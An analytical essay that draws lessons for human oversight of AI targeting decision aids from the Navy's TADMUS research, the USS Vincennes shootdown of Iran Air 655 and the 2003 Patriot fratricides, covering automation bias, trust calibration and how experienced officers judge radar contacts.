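# Lessons of naval tactical decision research for human oversight of AI decision aids

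## The naval research and the AI decision aids it is applied to

Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) was a US Navy research programme of the 1990s. Its researchers studied how officers aboard a warship judge whether an approaching aircraft is a threat, and how training and better displays might help them. Armed forces now use AI decision aids to choose targets. These aids use artificial intelligence to detect, classify, rank or recommend, but leave the formal decision to a person. The people who approve or reject the output face some of the difficulties that the naval researchers studied.

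The programme goes back to 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire, and two missiles hit the airliner. In comments accompanying the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire, and that the captain himself had less than a minute to decide.

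The Navy came to suspect stress because the ship's data tapes contradicted what the crew remembered seeing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancy. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role", and he recommended a Navy study of stress in ships with highly sophisticated command systems. A congressional investigation also suggested that emotional stress had contributed, and the Navy set up TADMUS to find out how stress affects decisions, according to *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996). However, the two specialists reached Bahrain only after the formal hearings had closed, and they offered stress as their best explanation for the discrepancy,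 not as a cause they had measured. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical command, reports that some officers instead blamed Rogers for over-aggressive actions that had put his ship in a bad position to begin with.

### The combat information center

A combat information center is the compartment of a warship where the crew combines sensor data and directs the weapons. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. On an Aegis ship, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer together assess contacts and decide on weapons. Other team members each handle part of the information. *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) lists four of these positions: an anti-air warfare coordinator, a tactical information coordinator, an identification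 supervisor, and an electronic warfare supervisor, who watches for radar signals from other craft. The team talks over headsets, so much of what the two senior officers know about an aircraft reaches them as speech.

A track is the combat system's record of one radar contact. The system gives each track a number, which the crew use to refer to it, and keeps its position, course, speed and altitude up to date. An officer can read these details by selecting the track's symbol on the screen, which brings them up in a small table called the character readout. The large screens in front of the captain of Vincennes could not show altitude in real time, so to learn whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, he had to compare successive altitude readings in the table or ask somebody.

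Some of the evidence of an aircraft's identity comes from the aircraft itself. The ship sends a radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code in one of several modes. Mode II is for military aircraft. Mode III is the civil mode, but military aircraft can also use it, and an attacker can keep its transponder silent. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled that the Iranian F-4s that threatened US ships in April 1988 had not answered in any mode. A transponder reply is therefore only a clue to identity, and sometimes a weak one. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to make that judgement. This limitation is much of the reason the naval research is of interest today, because classification is among the first jobs that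 an AI decision aid takes over.

### What TADMUS was

The Office of Naval Technology funded the programme at first, and the Office of Naval Research did so later. Navy laboratories in San Diego and Orlando ran it jointly. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith), a progress paper of June 1999, divides the programme into seven years of separate work on training and decision support, followed by two final years of testing them together, which puts the start at about 1990. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) also traces the programme to the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark, in which an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with missiles while the crew held its fire. Together, the two incidents show both errors that an officer in this position can make, and any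 change that makes one rarer is liable to make the other more common.

The Orlando group worked mainly on training in decision skills, teamwork, briefing and debriefing, and coping with stress. That work is mostly about how a team behaves. The findings relevant to AI decision aids concern how officers assess contacts, how stress affects the officers, and how displays can reduce its effects.

The programme drew its theory from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied experienced people working under time pressure, with poor data and shifting goals. In his account, they recognise a situation as a familiar kind, which suggests a course of action, and they seldom compare options. The naval researchers called the recognition step feature matching, in which an officer compares what a track is doing with patterns known from experience. When the data conflict or have gaps, the officer may use story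 generation, which means building an explanation that would account for all the data. Either method can lead to a framing error, in which the officer keeps the first assessment of a contact even though later information contradicts it.

To study this under controlled conditions, the San Diego laboratory converted an anti-submarine trainer into a simulator of an Aegis combat information center. The simulator had six linked consoles, could include up to 150 moving ships and aircraft in a scenario, and logged what each person did. The same laboratory designed a display for the two senior officers. According to Morrison and colleagues, the design rule was that the display should not filter or extensively process the data and should leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. The designers did not follow this rule entirely, since one part of the screen showed the system's own assessment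 of a track as a threat or a non-threat. It also listed the evidence for and against that assessment, what was unknown, and the assumptions needed to accept it. Such a panel can be called an evidence display. An officer reading it did, on a small scale, what the reviewer of an AI decision aid does now.

### From sensor data to a recommended target

The Maven Smart System, which US military commands around the world use, is a present-day example of an AI decision aid. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the functions that make up such an aid, using Maven as the baseline.

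The software first takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather data and sometimes social media feeds, and works out which items concern the same object. An error at this stage can carry through all the later ones. On Vincennes, a person made this kind of error by attaching a stray military transponder reply to the airliner's track.

The next step is detection and classification. A statistical model trained on many labelled examples scores each candidate object by how closely it resembles, say, a missile launcher. Only candidates that score above a set threshold appear on the user's screen. A low threshold produces many false alarms and a high one hides real launchers, so whoever sets it makes part of the decision before any reviewer looks.

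The aid then turns its knowledge base into advice for a particular user. An artillery officer in a corps headquarters, for example, may get a list of likely threats, an order of priority and a suggestion of which units are best placed to fire. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish aids that describe a situation, aids that predict what will happen and aids that prescribe an action, and note that one system may do all three. A reviewer can often check a description against another source, but a prescription is harder to check because it combines many descriptions with some value judgements. Some aids also reportedly nominate individual people because their pattern of daily life correlates with that of people already under suspicion.

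At this point a Maven user approves or rejects the target. If the user approves it, the software formats the orders and sends them straight to the system that controls the artillery, so nobody has to retype the data. This removes a slow, error-prone step, but it may also remove a chance for someone to notice that the target looks wrong.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. They favour wider adoption, but they compare only staff numbers, which does not show whether 20 people catch as many bad targets as 2,000 did.

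An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention once somebody has activated it. If it misidentifies a target, it attacks unless something stops it, while a decision aid's misidentification does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Whether a machine is a decision aid or an autonomous weapon depends as much on how people set it up and use it as on its design. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air defence system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. They also warn that a decision aid effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if its operators approve its recommendations without scrutiny.

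With a human "in the loop", the machine's output has no effect until someone approves it, whereas with a human "on the loop", the machine acts unless someone stops it. If the person is distracted or unsure and does nothing, an attack goes ahead only when the human is on the loop.

### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a civilian lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Reviewing recommended targets can catch errors of commission but does little about omissions, because what the software has missed never comes up for approval.

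Blanchard and Bruun define automation bias more loosely, as people placing more trust in an automated system than in their own critical thinking. That trust can be sensible if the system is more accurate than the person. A definition tied to accuracy avoids counting sensible trust as bias, but it means that nobody can diagnose automation bias without knowing how often the system is right.

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting advice because it comes from a machine, even though it is better than the alternative. For example, a commander might believe that computers know nothing about war and so ignore a correct warning that there are civilians in a building.

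Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on an aid matches the aid's reliability, both overall and case by case. A person's reliance can match the aid's reliability overall but not case by case. Suppose an aid labels tracks "threat" or "no threat" and is right 90 times in 100. An officer who follows it every time makes 10 errors. A second officer overrules it in 10 cases picked at random, and so relies on it as often as it is right. On average, this officer overrules nine correct answers and one wrong one, and so makes 18 errors. Human approval reduces errors only if the person overrules more wrong answers than right ones, which requires information or skill that the machine lacks.

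### From radar tracks to model outputs

The officers in the TADMUS studies watched radar tracks for minutes at a time, rather than working through lists produced by large statistical models. Applying the findings to AI decision aids is therefore an argument by analogy, and the analogy is stronger in some respects than in others.

The most obvious similarity is the shortage of time. In a March 2026 post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper, the current head of Central Command, wrote that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. But time pressure does not always have the same source. Flight 655 was closing on Vincennes at five or six miles a minute, and the ship's crew could not slow it down. A headquarters that plans strikes for the following days sets much of its own pace, and the standard US cycle for planning air attacks still takes 72 hours.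 A commander can choose to reduce time pressure that comes from wanting more strikes per day.

The naval and AI cases are more alike in their ambiguity. Flight 655's altitude was consistent with either an airliner or an attacker, and an attacker might well have flown in a civil air corridor as cover. A man whose movements resemble those of suspected fighters presents the same kind of problem, because an innocent man's movements may produce the same data. The harm is also similar. Nobody can undo a missile strike, so a check has to work before the decision is made.

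One difference is how easily a person can check the machine's output. A radar altitude is a single quantity with a plain meaning, and an officer who doubts a colleague's report of it can look at the readout. A machine-learning model computes its score from a very large number of learned weights, and there may be no comparable place to look. Blanchard and Bruun add that such systems tend to fail in settings unlike those they were built for, in ways that users find hard to predict or even notice.

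Air planning also involves far more decisions about targets than a warship's crew faces. The crew may have many contacts on the screen but seldom has to decide whether to fire, while the air planning cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets at a time. If most recommendations are sound, the reviewer has to stay alert through a long run of correct ones, which is a different problem from that of a captain facing one frightening aircraft.

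A reviewer may also work in a headquarters far from the front and be in no danger. The men in Vincennes heard their own guns, felt the ship heel over and believed that an aircraft was coming to attack them. Distance removes one strong reason to fire early, and probably much of the stress that TADMUS was named for. It does not necessarily give the reviewer a poorer view of the target, since the captain of Vincennes had no aircraft to send for a look and decided on data alone.

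These differences affect some naval findings more than others. The tendency to hold on to a first assessment seems likely to carry over, because it depends more on human memory and attention than on radar. The findings about stress on a ship under threat carry over less well. It is harder to tell whether the work on displays carries over. The naval evidence display listed facts about a track that officers already knew how to interpret. For a statistical model, somebody must first produce such a list, and the reasons on it may not be the ones that affected the score.

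## What the investigations of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns found

The evidence in Admiral Fogarty's investigation of the loss of Flight 655 suggests that the crew of Vincennes misread correct data because they had already decided what the aircraft was. Some writers on AI decision aids say instead that the crew trusted a computer too much, and others that the crew overruled a computer that was right, but the investigation gives little support to either view.

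The evidence on the Vincennes shootdown is unusually good for an accident. Aegis recorded on tape the position, altitude and transponder replies of every contact, along with most of the buttons that operators pressed, and the ship recorded its radio warnings. The investigators could compare the crew's memories with the system's data. But they could not recover the console actions of the people closest to the decision, who were the captain, the tactical action officer and the captain's air-warfare adviser, so for those three they had only testimony.

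### The seven minutes

The sequence below follows the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report, with times in Greenwich time and distances in nautical miles. At 06:47 the radar picked up an aircraft over the runway at Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy". A standing order required this label for every track that originated in Iran, so it reflected only where the aircraft came from. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable at his console, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes behind its scheduled 06:20 departure.

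The aircraft's track number then changed. Vincennes had first tracked it as 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the ships' data link as 4131, and the computer in Vincennes matched the two reports and kept Sides's number. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. In the next minute an operator in Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, and would therefore have seen the strike aircraft's data.

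Fogarty concluded that the data link had caused no mix-up, because it never applied track number 4131 to two aircraft at once. An officer could still have called up the old track number by mistake, and the tapes cannot show whether any of the senior officers did. But the timeline gives only one altitude for the distant aircraft, so there is no evidence that it was descending.

At about 06:50 the identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply with a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had read it from a separate device that picks up replies from one chosen distance and does not automatically follow an aircraft. He had selected Flight 655 as it took off and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the device was still set to the airfield after the airliner had flown on. Atmospheric conditions allowed signals to travel unusually far that day, and Fogarty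 thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. Aegis, which sent its own queries, received only the airliner's civil code throughout.

The tactical information coordinator testified that he queried the aircraft again after this report and got only a civil-mode reply. He still reported it as an F-14, and another operator put an "F-14" tag on the large screens, which from then on displayed the crew's guess alongside the radar data.

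The captain's adviser radioed the task force commander that an F-14 was closing and that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no live data to check the identification against. At around the same time, another officer aboard the Vincennes saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing. He jumped up and told the captain and the adviser that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

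Captain Rogers was focused mostly on the Iranian gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring another to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks. The internal voice circuit was so busy that people had trouble passing information.

Vincennes meanwhile broadcast warnings on a military and a civil emergency frequency. As far as anyone knew, the airliner could not receive the military one, and Fogarty thought its pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to be listening to the civil one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The ship's crew still took the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility.

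Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had not detected any fighter radar. He then heard reports that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards him. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05, when the aircraft was less than 12 miles away, above 12,000 feet and still climbing. The first missile hit it 38 seconds later.

### What the crew remembered

Several members of the crew were sure that they had seen the aircraft descend. The table compares four of their recollections with the tapes.

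| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet (a radar operator) |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet (another console operator) |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet (an air controller) |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet (the same radar operator) |

The recalled altitudes are too high at first and too low later, so together they describe a descent when the aircraft was climbing. By his own account, the radar operator in the table also made the warnings on the military frequency. In recordings of those warnings, he reports 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 feet at 06:51 and 9,000 feet at 06:52, which all agree with the ship's data. He apparently read out correct, rising altitudes within about three minutes of the launch but later recalled different ones.

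The figure of 7,800 feet probably comes from 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the aircraft passed through that altitude as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty gave this explanation for one controller's testimony, and it may apply to others who remembered the same number. The ship's message to its superiors that day also wrongly reported the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* (1988), Admiral Crowe at first told the public, incorrectly, that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal air corridor.

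The captain and his adviser acted on reports of descent before the launch, so errors in later memory cannot fully explain those reports. Fogarty found that the captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. Crowe estimated that this left 20 to 30 seconds between the first false report and the decision to fire. General Crist said the adviser gave the captain false information during the last minute and 40 seconds. The endorsements do not reconcile these figures.

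### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

The crew of Sides tracked Flight 655 too and heard Vincennes call it an F-14. Two of them recalled seeing a civil-mode code and deciding the aircraft was a regular Iranian passenger flight. They said they had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. An observer described growing excitement in the compartment, with people yelling about a commercial aircraft.

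The captain of Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He based this judgment on how far from his ship the aircraft would pass, what an F-14 could do against ships, the lack of radar emissions, and past experience. Most of these reasons would have held even if the aircraft had been an F-14, so he had less need to decide whether it was an airliner.

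The experience of Sides shows that people looking at the same aircraft could reach a better answer, but not that they were better judges. The aircraft was heading straight for Vincennes but crossing in front of Sides, which was not in the gun battle. Sides' crew also gave their evidence after everyone knew what the aircraft was, and the investigators had no data tapes from the ship to check that evidence against.

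### Trusting the machine, rejecting it, or not looking at it

The idea that the crew deferred to a computer dates from the day of the shootdown. Crowe told a briefing that the ship's radar operators had received "electronic indications" of an F-14 (Los Angeles Times, 1988), which sounded as if Aegis had identified the aircraft. By August, however, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* (1988) was reporting, based on leaks, that the investigation blamed the operators.

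The identification supervisor put misplaced trust in his device, assuming that a reply came from the aircraft he had selected when it came from somewhere else. But the officers above him relied mainly on people, and more reliance on their equipment would probably have helped in this case. Rogers did not usually consult his character readout, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. His adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. According to Crist, a quick look at the console in front of the adviser would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information.

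In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use the case as an example of harm from bias against automation. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but that the crew did not seem to recognise this information.

The statement about altitude is correct, but the investigation contradicts the statement about identity. People supplied every identification in the timeline. An operator entered "unknown assumed enemy", the supervisor announced the F-14, and a third man put the tag on the screen. Aegis could assign identities automatically, but the rule described in the report applied only to aircraft above 55,000 feet flying at 1,150 knots or more. Flight 655 never exceeded 13,500 feet or about 385 knots. Aegis did log a civil-mode transponder code, but military aircraft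 can send one too, so the code did not identify the aircraft. Crowe wrote that the sensors gave no clear indication that the aircraft was not an F-14.

Kahn and colleagues cite only *The Human-Machine Team Failed Vincennes* (Tingle, 2019) for their claim, a translated article first published in the US Naval Institute's magazine in 2018. They acknowledge in another note that TADMUS researchers pointed to the design of the Aegis displays and to framing errors, which later simulator tests examined.

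If officers know an AI decision aid's output and wrongly disbelieve it, its designers may need to give them more reason to trust it. There is little sign that this happened on the Vincennes. The correct altitude was on the consoles but not on the large screens, and the officers who most needed it did not check. Telling them to trust the system more would not have been enough unless it also led them to check the altitude on a console.

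The best evidence that someone misread data under a fixed expectation comes from the tactical information coordinator. His readout would have shown a steady climb while he was reporting a descent, and he had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14. The Navy's medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people reject or distort data that do not fit the story they expect. This is close to what the naval researchers called a framing error.

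Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. Once the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the coordinator called out its range whenever the circuit was free. Listeners might have mistaken the falling ranges for altitudes, or the coordinator might have read the wrong line of his display. An expectation of attack would still help explain why nobody questioned the reports. The ship did not record the circuit he used, so his exact words are lost.

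It is also uncertain how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an unidentified aircraft on the same course would have been just as worrying. Rogers gave 16 reasons for judging the track hostile and deciding to fire. Fogarty identified two of them, the military code and the descent, as conflicting with the ship's data. Most of the others were true, but they fitted a fighter and a late airliner from a shared airfield equally well. On Crowe's view, the captain would still have faced an ambiguous aircraft and the same deadline if both errors had been corrected.

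Blaming the operators also doesn't settle whether the equipment suited them. Fogarty found that Aegis "functioned as designed", which doesn't show that the design was good. He recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder device follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted vital data displayed separately so that the captain and his assistants would not have to look back and forth between displays. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* (1988), Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing of operators and changes to the displays. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to the risk of military accidents, takes Vincennes as one of its four cases and gives more weight to design flaws. It traces them to decisions by procurement officials and contractors, without denying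 that people also made mistakes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot cases are much better examples of people accepting a machine's error. The US Army's Patriot, like Aegis, tracks aircraft and missiles and guides its own missiles to them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the system misclassified each aircraft. In a third incident that year, a Patriot battery was attacked after being mistaken for an enemy missile site.

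According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and the human in the loop confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. In this mode, the system identifies threats and prioritises them, but a person has to order each engagement. Kahn and colleagues do not describe what else the crews could see or how many seconds they had, so it is hard to say whether a more sceptical crew could have caught the mistake.

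A Defense Science Board review in 2005 found a chain of human and machine failures. It considered Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software a poor fit for the mission. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default because operators had very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. That is a good reason to automate when the classification is right, but operators have just as little time when the system has misclassified an aircraft that poses no danger.

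John Hawley, who co-wrote a 2006 Army Research Laboratory report on how people supervise air defence systems, put much of the blame on training. In work quoted by Kahn and colleagues, he criticised the Army for drilling crews in routines rather than teaching them to use judgement. The crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. He concluded that a semi-automatic system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

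The reasoning is that someone who has only practised responding to a prompt has no grounds for refusing it, and so approves right and wrong classifications alike. The person still has the authority to refuse, but the battery fires at the same targets as it would in automatic mode, slightly later.

This seems right, but other conditions can have the same effect. A well-trained operator who has five seconds to decide, or who sees only the machine's label on the screen, may also have no grounds for refusing. Training did not prevent the Vincennes shootdown. The Navy had given the ship its highest readiness ratings before deployment, and most of the air-defence team were experienced.

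The one weak position was that of the anti-air warfare coordinator, who was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training. This supports Hawley's point. The coordinator repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while trying to authorise the missiles, and a colleague waiting for him pressed his own request button more than 20 times. Crist thought that putting him in that position had removed a second check on what the captain heard. The officer who would normally have done the job sat beside the captain as his adviser and also had to handle radio reports to headquarters.

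*Machine Failing* disagrees with the emphasis on crews and their organisation. It attributes a computer malfunction in the Patriot case to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. Better training might have saved the aircraft if the crews had any independent sign that the classification was wrong. Otherwise, only better software, better displays or a rule against firing on the classification alone could have done so. The Defense Science Board's findings suggest that several of these were at fault, but do not show which change would have been enough.

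### How the Army and the Navy used similar systems

CSET mainly compares the two services. Both Aegis and Patriot can identify a track automatically or leave that to a person. Both can recommend threats for a person to engage, and both can fire by themselves unless a person stops them. Kahn and colleagues argue that the services used these similar systems very differently.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army built its practice around the machine, with an automatic default and drill-based training, while the Navy built its practice around people. Several sailors help identify a track even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and a Navy training manual includes a warning that the transponder equipment may be faulty. Each approach has led to a disaster, so they conclude that neither is inherently safe and that each service should review its rules as the technology changes.

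The comparison is useful for showing that whether an operator's approval is a meaningful check depends partly on staffing, training and default settings, which a description of the software would not reveal. It is weaker as an explanation of the accidents. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it cannot show what the crew had learned. Its rule that sailors should assume a contact is an enemy if it does not give the correct transponder reply and time is short is also more a bias towards firing than towards human judgement.

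Some of the difference that Kahn and colleagues attribute to organisational preference may instead come from the targets each service expected. A ballistic missile leaves little time to deliberate, and the Army's default partly reflects this. An aircraft approaching at the speed of an airliner gives a ship's crew a few minutes for warnings and checks. Two failures are not enough to separate these explanations.

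### What the accident record leaves out

An accident report starts from a failure, so it doesn't count the times when the same people and equipment got it right. The Vincennes investigation does include some figures on ordinary traffic. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, but only two of these were commercial flights. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in one week that July, so crews evidently left most airliners alone.

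Most of those airliners were probably easy to identify, however, because they kept away from Iran and cruised at high altitude. The report does not give the useful figure, which is how often crews correctly recognised a late, low-flying airliner coming straight at them from an Iranian military airfield.

The Patriot record has the same gap. Kahn and colleagues describe the system as largely successful since the late 1980s, but they do not say how many tracks it classified in 2003 or how many errors its crews caught. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the crews showed automation bias. Approving nearly every classification might be sensible if the system errs once in 10,000 tracks, but reckless if it errs once in 20. Laboratory experiments on wrong advice can measure both kinds of outcome, though not under combat conditions.

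Hindsight also affects which details seem important. The officer who called out a possible airliner now looks as if he could have saved Flight 655. At the time, his was one report among many, and it conflicted with a military transponder code that others believed they had seen. If the aircraft had been an F-14 on an attack run, an investigator might have described the captain's raised hand as a refusal to be distracted. After the attack on USS Stark the year before, the Navy worried about crews who waited too long.

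The investigators' own position may have made them more lenient. Fogarty was on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for the ships, and he finished his report 25 days after the shootdown. He had no flight recorder, wreckage or passenger list from Iran. He and both endorsers judged that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had been told, and the U.S. Department of Defense ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported. The tapes make the findings about altitude and transponder codes hard to dispute, but there is much less evidence for the judgements about what a reasonable officer would have done.

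## How naval commanders judged radar contacts

Accident investigations cover only encounters that ended badly. To learn how officers handle radar contacts more generally, researchers interviewed experienced Aegis crews about incidents at sea, and the TADMUS laboratory in San Diego put officers through simulated incidents. The interviews suggest that experienced officers usually recognise what they are looking at and seldom compare alternatives. In the simulator, officers of similar experience made many errors, mostly by omitting actions the rules required.

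Judging a radar contact is hard even with good data. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, estimate that an officer with complete information would use about twelve variables to judge an aircraft's identity and intent. Two or three of them are rarely enough. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat, and they worry more about one below 10,000 feet. Many aircraft fly between those heights, as Flight 655 did when Vincennes fired. A low aircraft that slows down may be getting a better aim, or it may have an innocent reason. The change in a reading is often more informative than its present value, so the officer has to remember earlier readings for every aircraft that matters.

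### Fourteen incidents from the fleet

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel for *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, using the Critical Decision Method, a semi-structured interview about a real incident. The researchers identified 183 decisions in the 14 incidents that interviewees described. They classed 103 as situation assessments, or judgements about what is going on, and the other 80 as choices of action.

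The officers made about 87% of their situation assessments by feature matching and the rest by story generation. When choosing an action, they recognised a suitable response about 95% of the time and compared several options in the other 5%. The recognised responses also count as decisions, because researchers in this tradition define a decision as a commitment to a course of action when plausible alternatives exist, even if the person never thinks of them (Klein, 2008).

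Later TADMUS papers report the shares a little differently. Morrison and colleagues give 12% for story generation and split the actions 94% to 6%, while Hutchins and colleagues give 13% for story generation. These gaps are trivial, since one decision out of 80 is more than one percentage point. The descriptions differ more. Kaempf and colleagues describe their 5% as comparisons between options, while Morrison and colleagues describe their 6% as cases in which an officer extrapolated a general strategy from past experience, which an officer can do without comparing options.

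Morrison and colleagues also say that in the 94% of cases, officers recognised which tactic applied under the rules of engagement. The high figure may therefore reflect the Navy's rules as much as the officers' expertise. An officer has little reason to think up alternatives if the Navy has already specified what to do about an aircraft that ignores a warning.

Only 20 of the 80 actions were meant to end the incident. Another 24 were meant to put the ship in a better tactical position, 22 to manage resources and 14 to get more information. Most of the commanders' choices were steps short of firing, such as warning an aircraft or watching how it reacted. Someone who reviews a recommended target may only be able to approve or reject it. A reviewer who can't also ask for another look at the target lacks a way of resolving doubt that the naval officers had.

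All these percentages depend on what people remembered and how analysts sorted it. The Vincennes crew's false memories are a reason for caution, and an officer who briefly considered a second option may not recall it. The 183 decisions also come from just 14 incidents, so they are not independent observations. Kaempf and Wolf had already written about such incidents with Klein, so they were not neutral about his theory. The broad finding that officers rarely list and score options probably holds despite these problems, but the exact split between feature matching and story generation is much less certain. For example, if an officer took an aircraft for a patrol plane because it flew up and down the coast, an analyst could reasonably classify that as either feature matching or a very short story.

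### Recognition-primed decision making

Klein developed his model from interviews with fire commanders about the hardest fires they had fought. The commanders insisted that they hardly ever compared options, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to narrow their options to perhaps two and choose between them. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes what they did instead, which he calls recognition-primed decision making.

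A person first sizes up the situation. If they recognise it as a familiar kind, they know four things at once: which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next, and how people usually respond. In the simplest case, they then respond in the usual way.

Officers can check an assessment by comparing what a contact does next with what they expected. An officer who has judged an aircraft to be an airliner expects it to climb steadily and keep to its route. If it dives instead, the surprise should prompt the officer to look for more information and reconsider. In a framing error, this check fails because the officer either does not notice the unexpected behavior or explains it away.

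When the stakes are high or the response is complicated, the person first tests it by mental simulation, imagining the action being carried out and looking for what would go wrong. Klein gives the example of a cruiser escorting an unarmed flagship when Iranian fighters approached. The obvious defence against a missile was chaff, a cloud of reflective material that draws the missile away from the ship. The officer in charge of electronic warfare imagined firing it and rejected the idea, because the cruiser was between the fighters and the flagship and the missile might go on to hit the flagship.

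When the simulation reveals a problem, the person fixes it if possible and otherwise tests the next most typical response. The person therefore considers options one at a time and takes the first that seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

This is much faster than the classical method of listing every option, weighting the criteria and rating each option against each criterion, and the person has an action ready almost from the start. But it depends on the initial recognition being correct. An officer who mistakes an airliner for a fighter will go on to simulate good ways of dealing with a fighter.

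Klein cites a study of chess players as confirmation that an experienced person's first idea is usually plausible. Chess is a favourable case for this claim because both players can see the whole board. A naval officer who recognises patterns well may still lack the one piece of data needed to tell two of them apart.

### When the data conflict

When no single pattern fits, an officer may turn to story generation. The theory comes from research by psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie on jurors, who arrange trial evidence into a narrative and choose the verdict that fits it. In their account, people have more confidence in a story if it covers more of the evidence, is coherent, has no plausible alternative and matches one of the available verdicts.

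The cruiser's captain used this method on the same fighters. In 1988 two Iranian F-4s took off and began to circle the end of their runway, coming closer to the American ships with each circle. The fighters switched on their search radars, and the leader then locked his fire-control radar, which is used to aim missiles, onto one of the two ships. The captain would have been justified in firing, but his mission was to reduce hostilities.

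The commander could not think of a plausible story in which the pilots meant to attack, because an attacker would not fly around in plain view and reveal himself by radar. The pilots also left their radars on while circling away from the ships, although the Iranians had trouble maintaining the sets and normally used them as little as possible. All of this made sense if the pilots were only harassing him. He sent radio warnings, broke the radar lock and waited, and the F-4s eventually left.

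Klein presents the case as an example of expert reasoning, and it shows an officer setting aside the most alarming interpretation. But Klein also writes that nobody can say whether holding fire was right. The aircraft's departure fits either harassment or an abandoned attack. The captain's method could also have misled him, since a clever attacker might behave conspicuously to look harmless.

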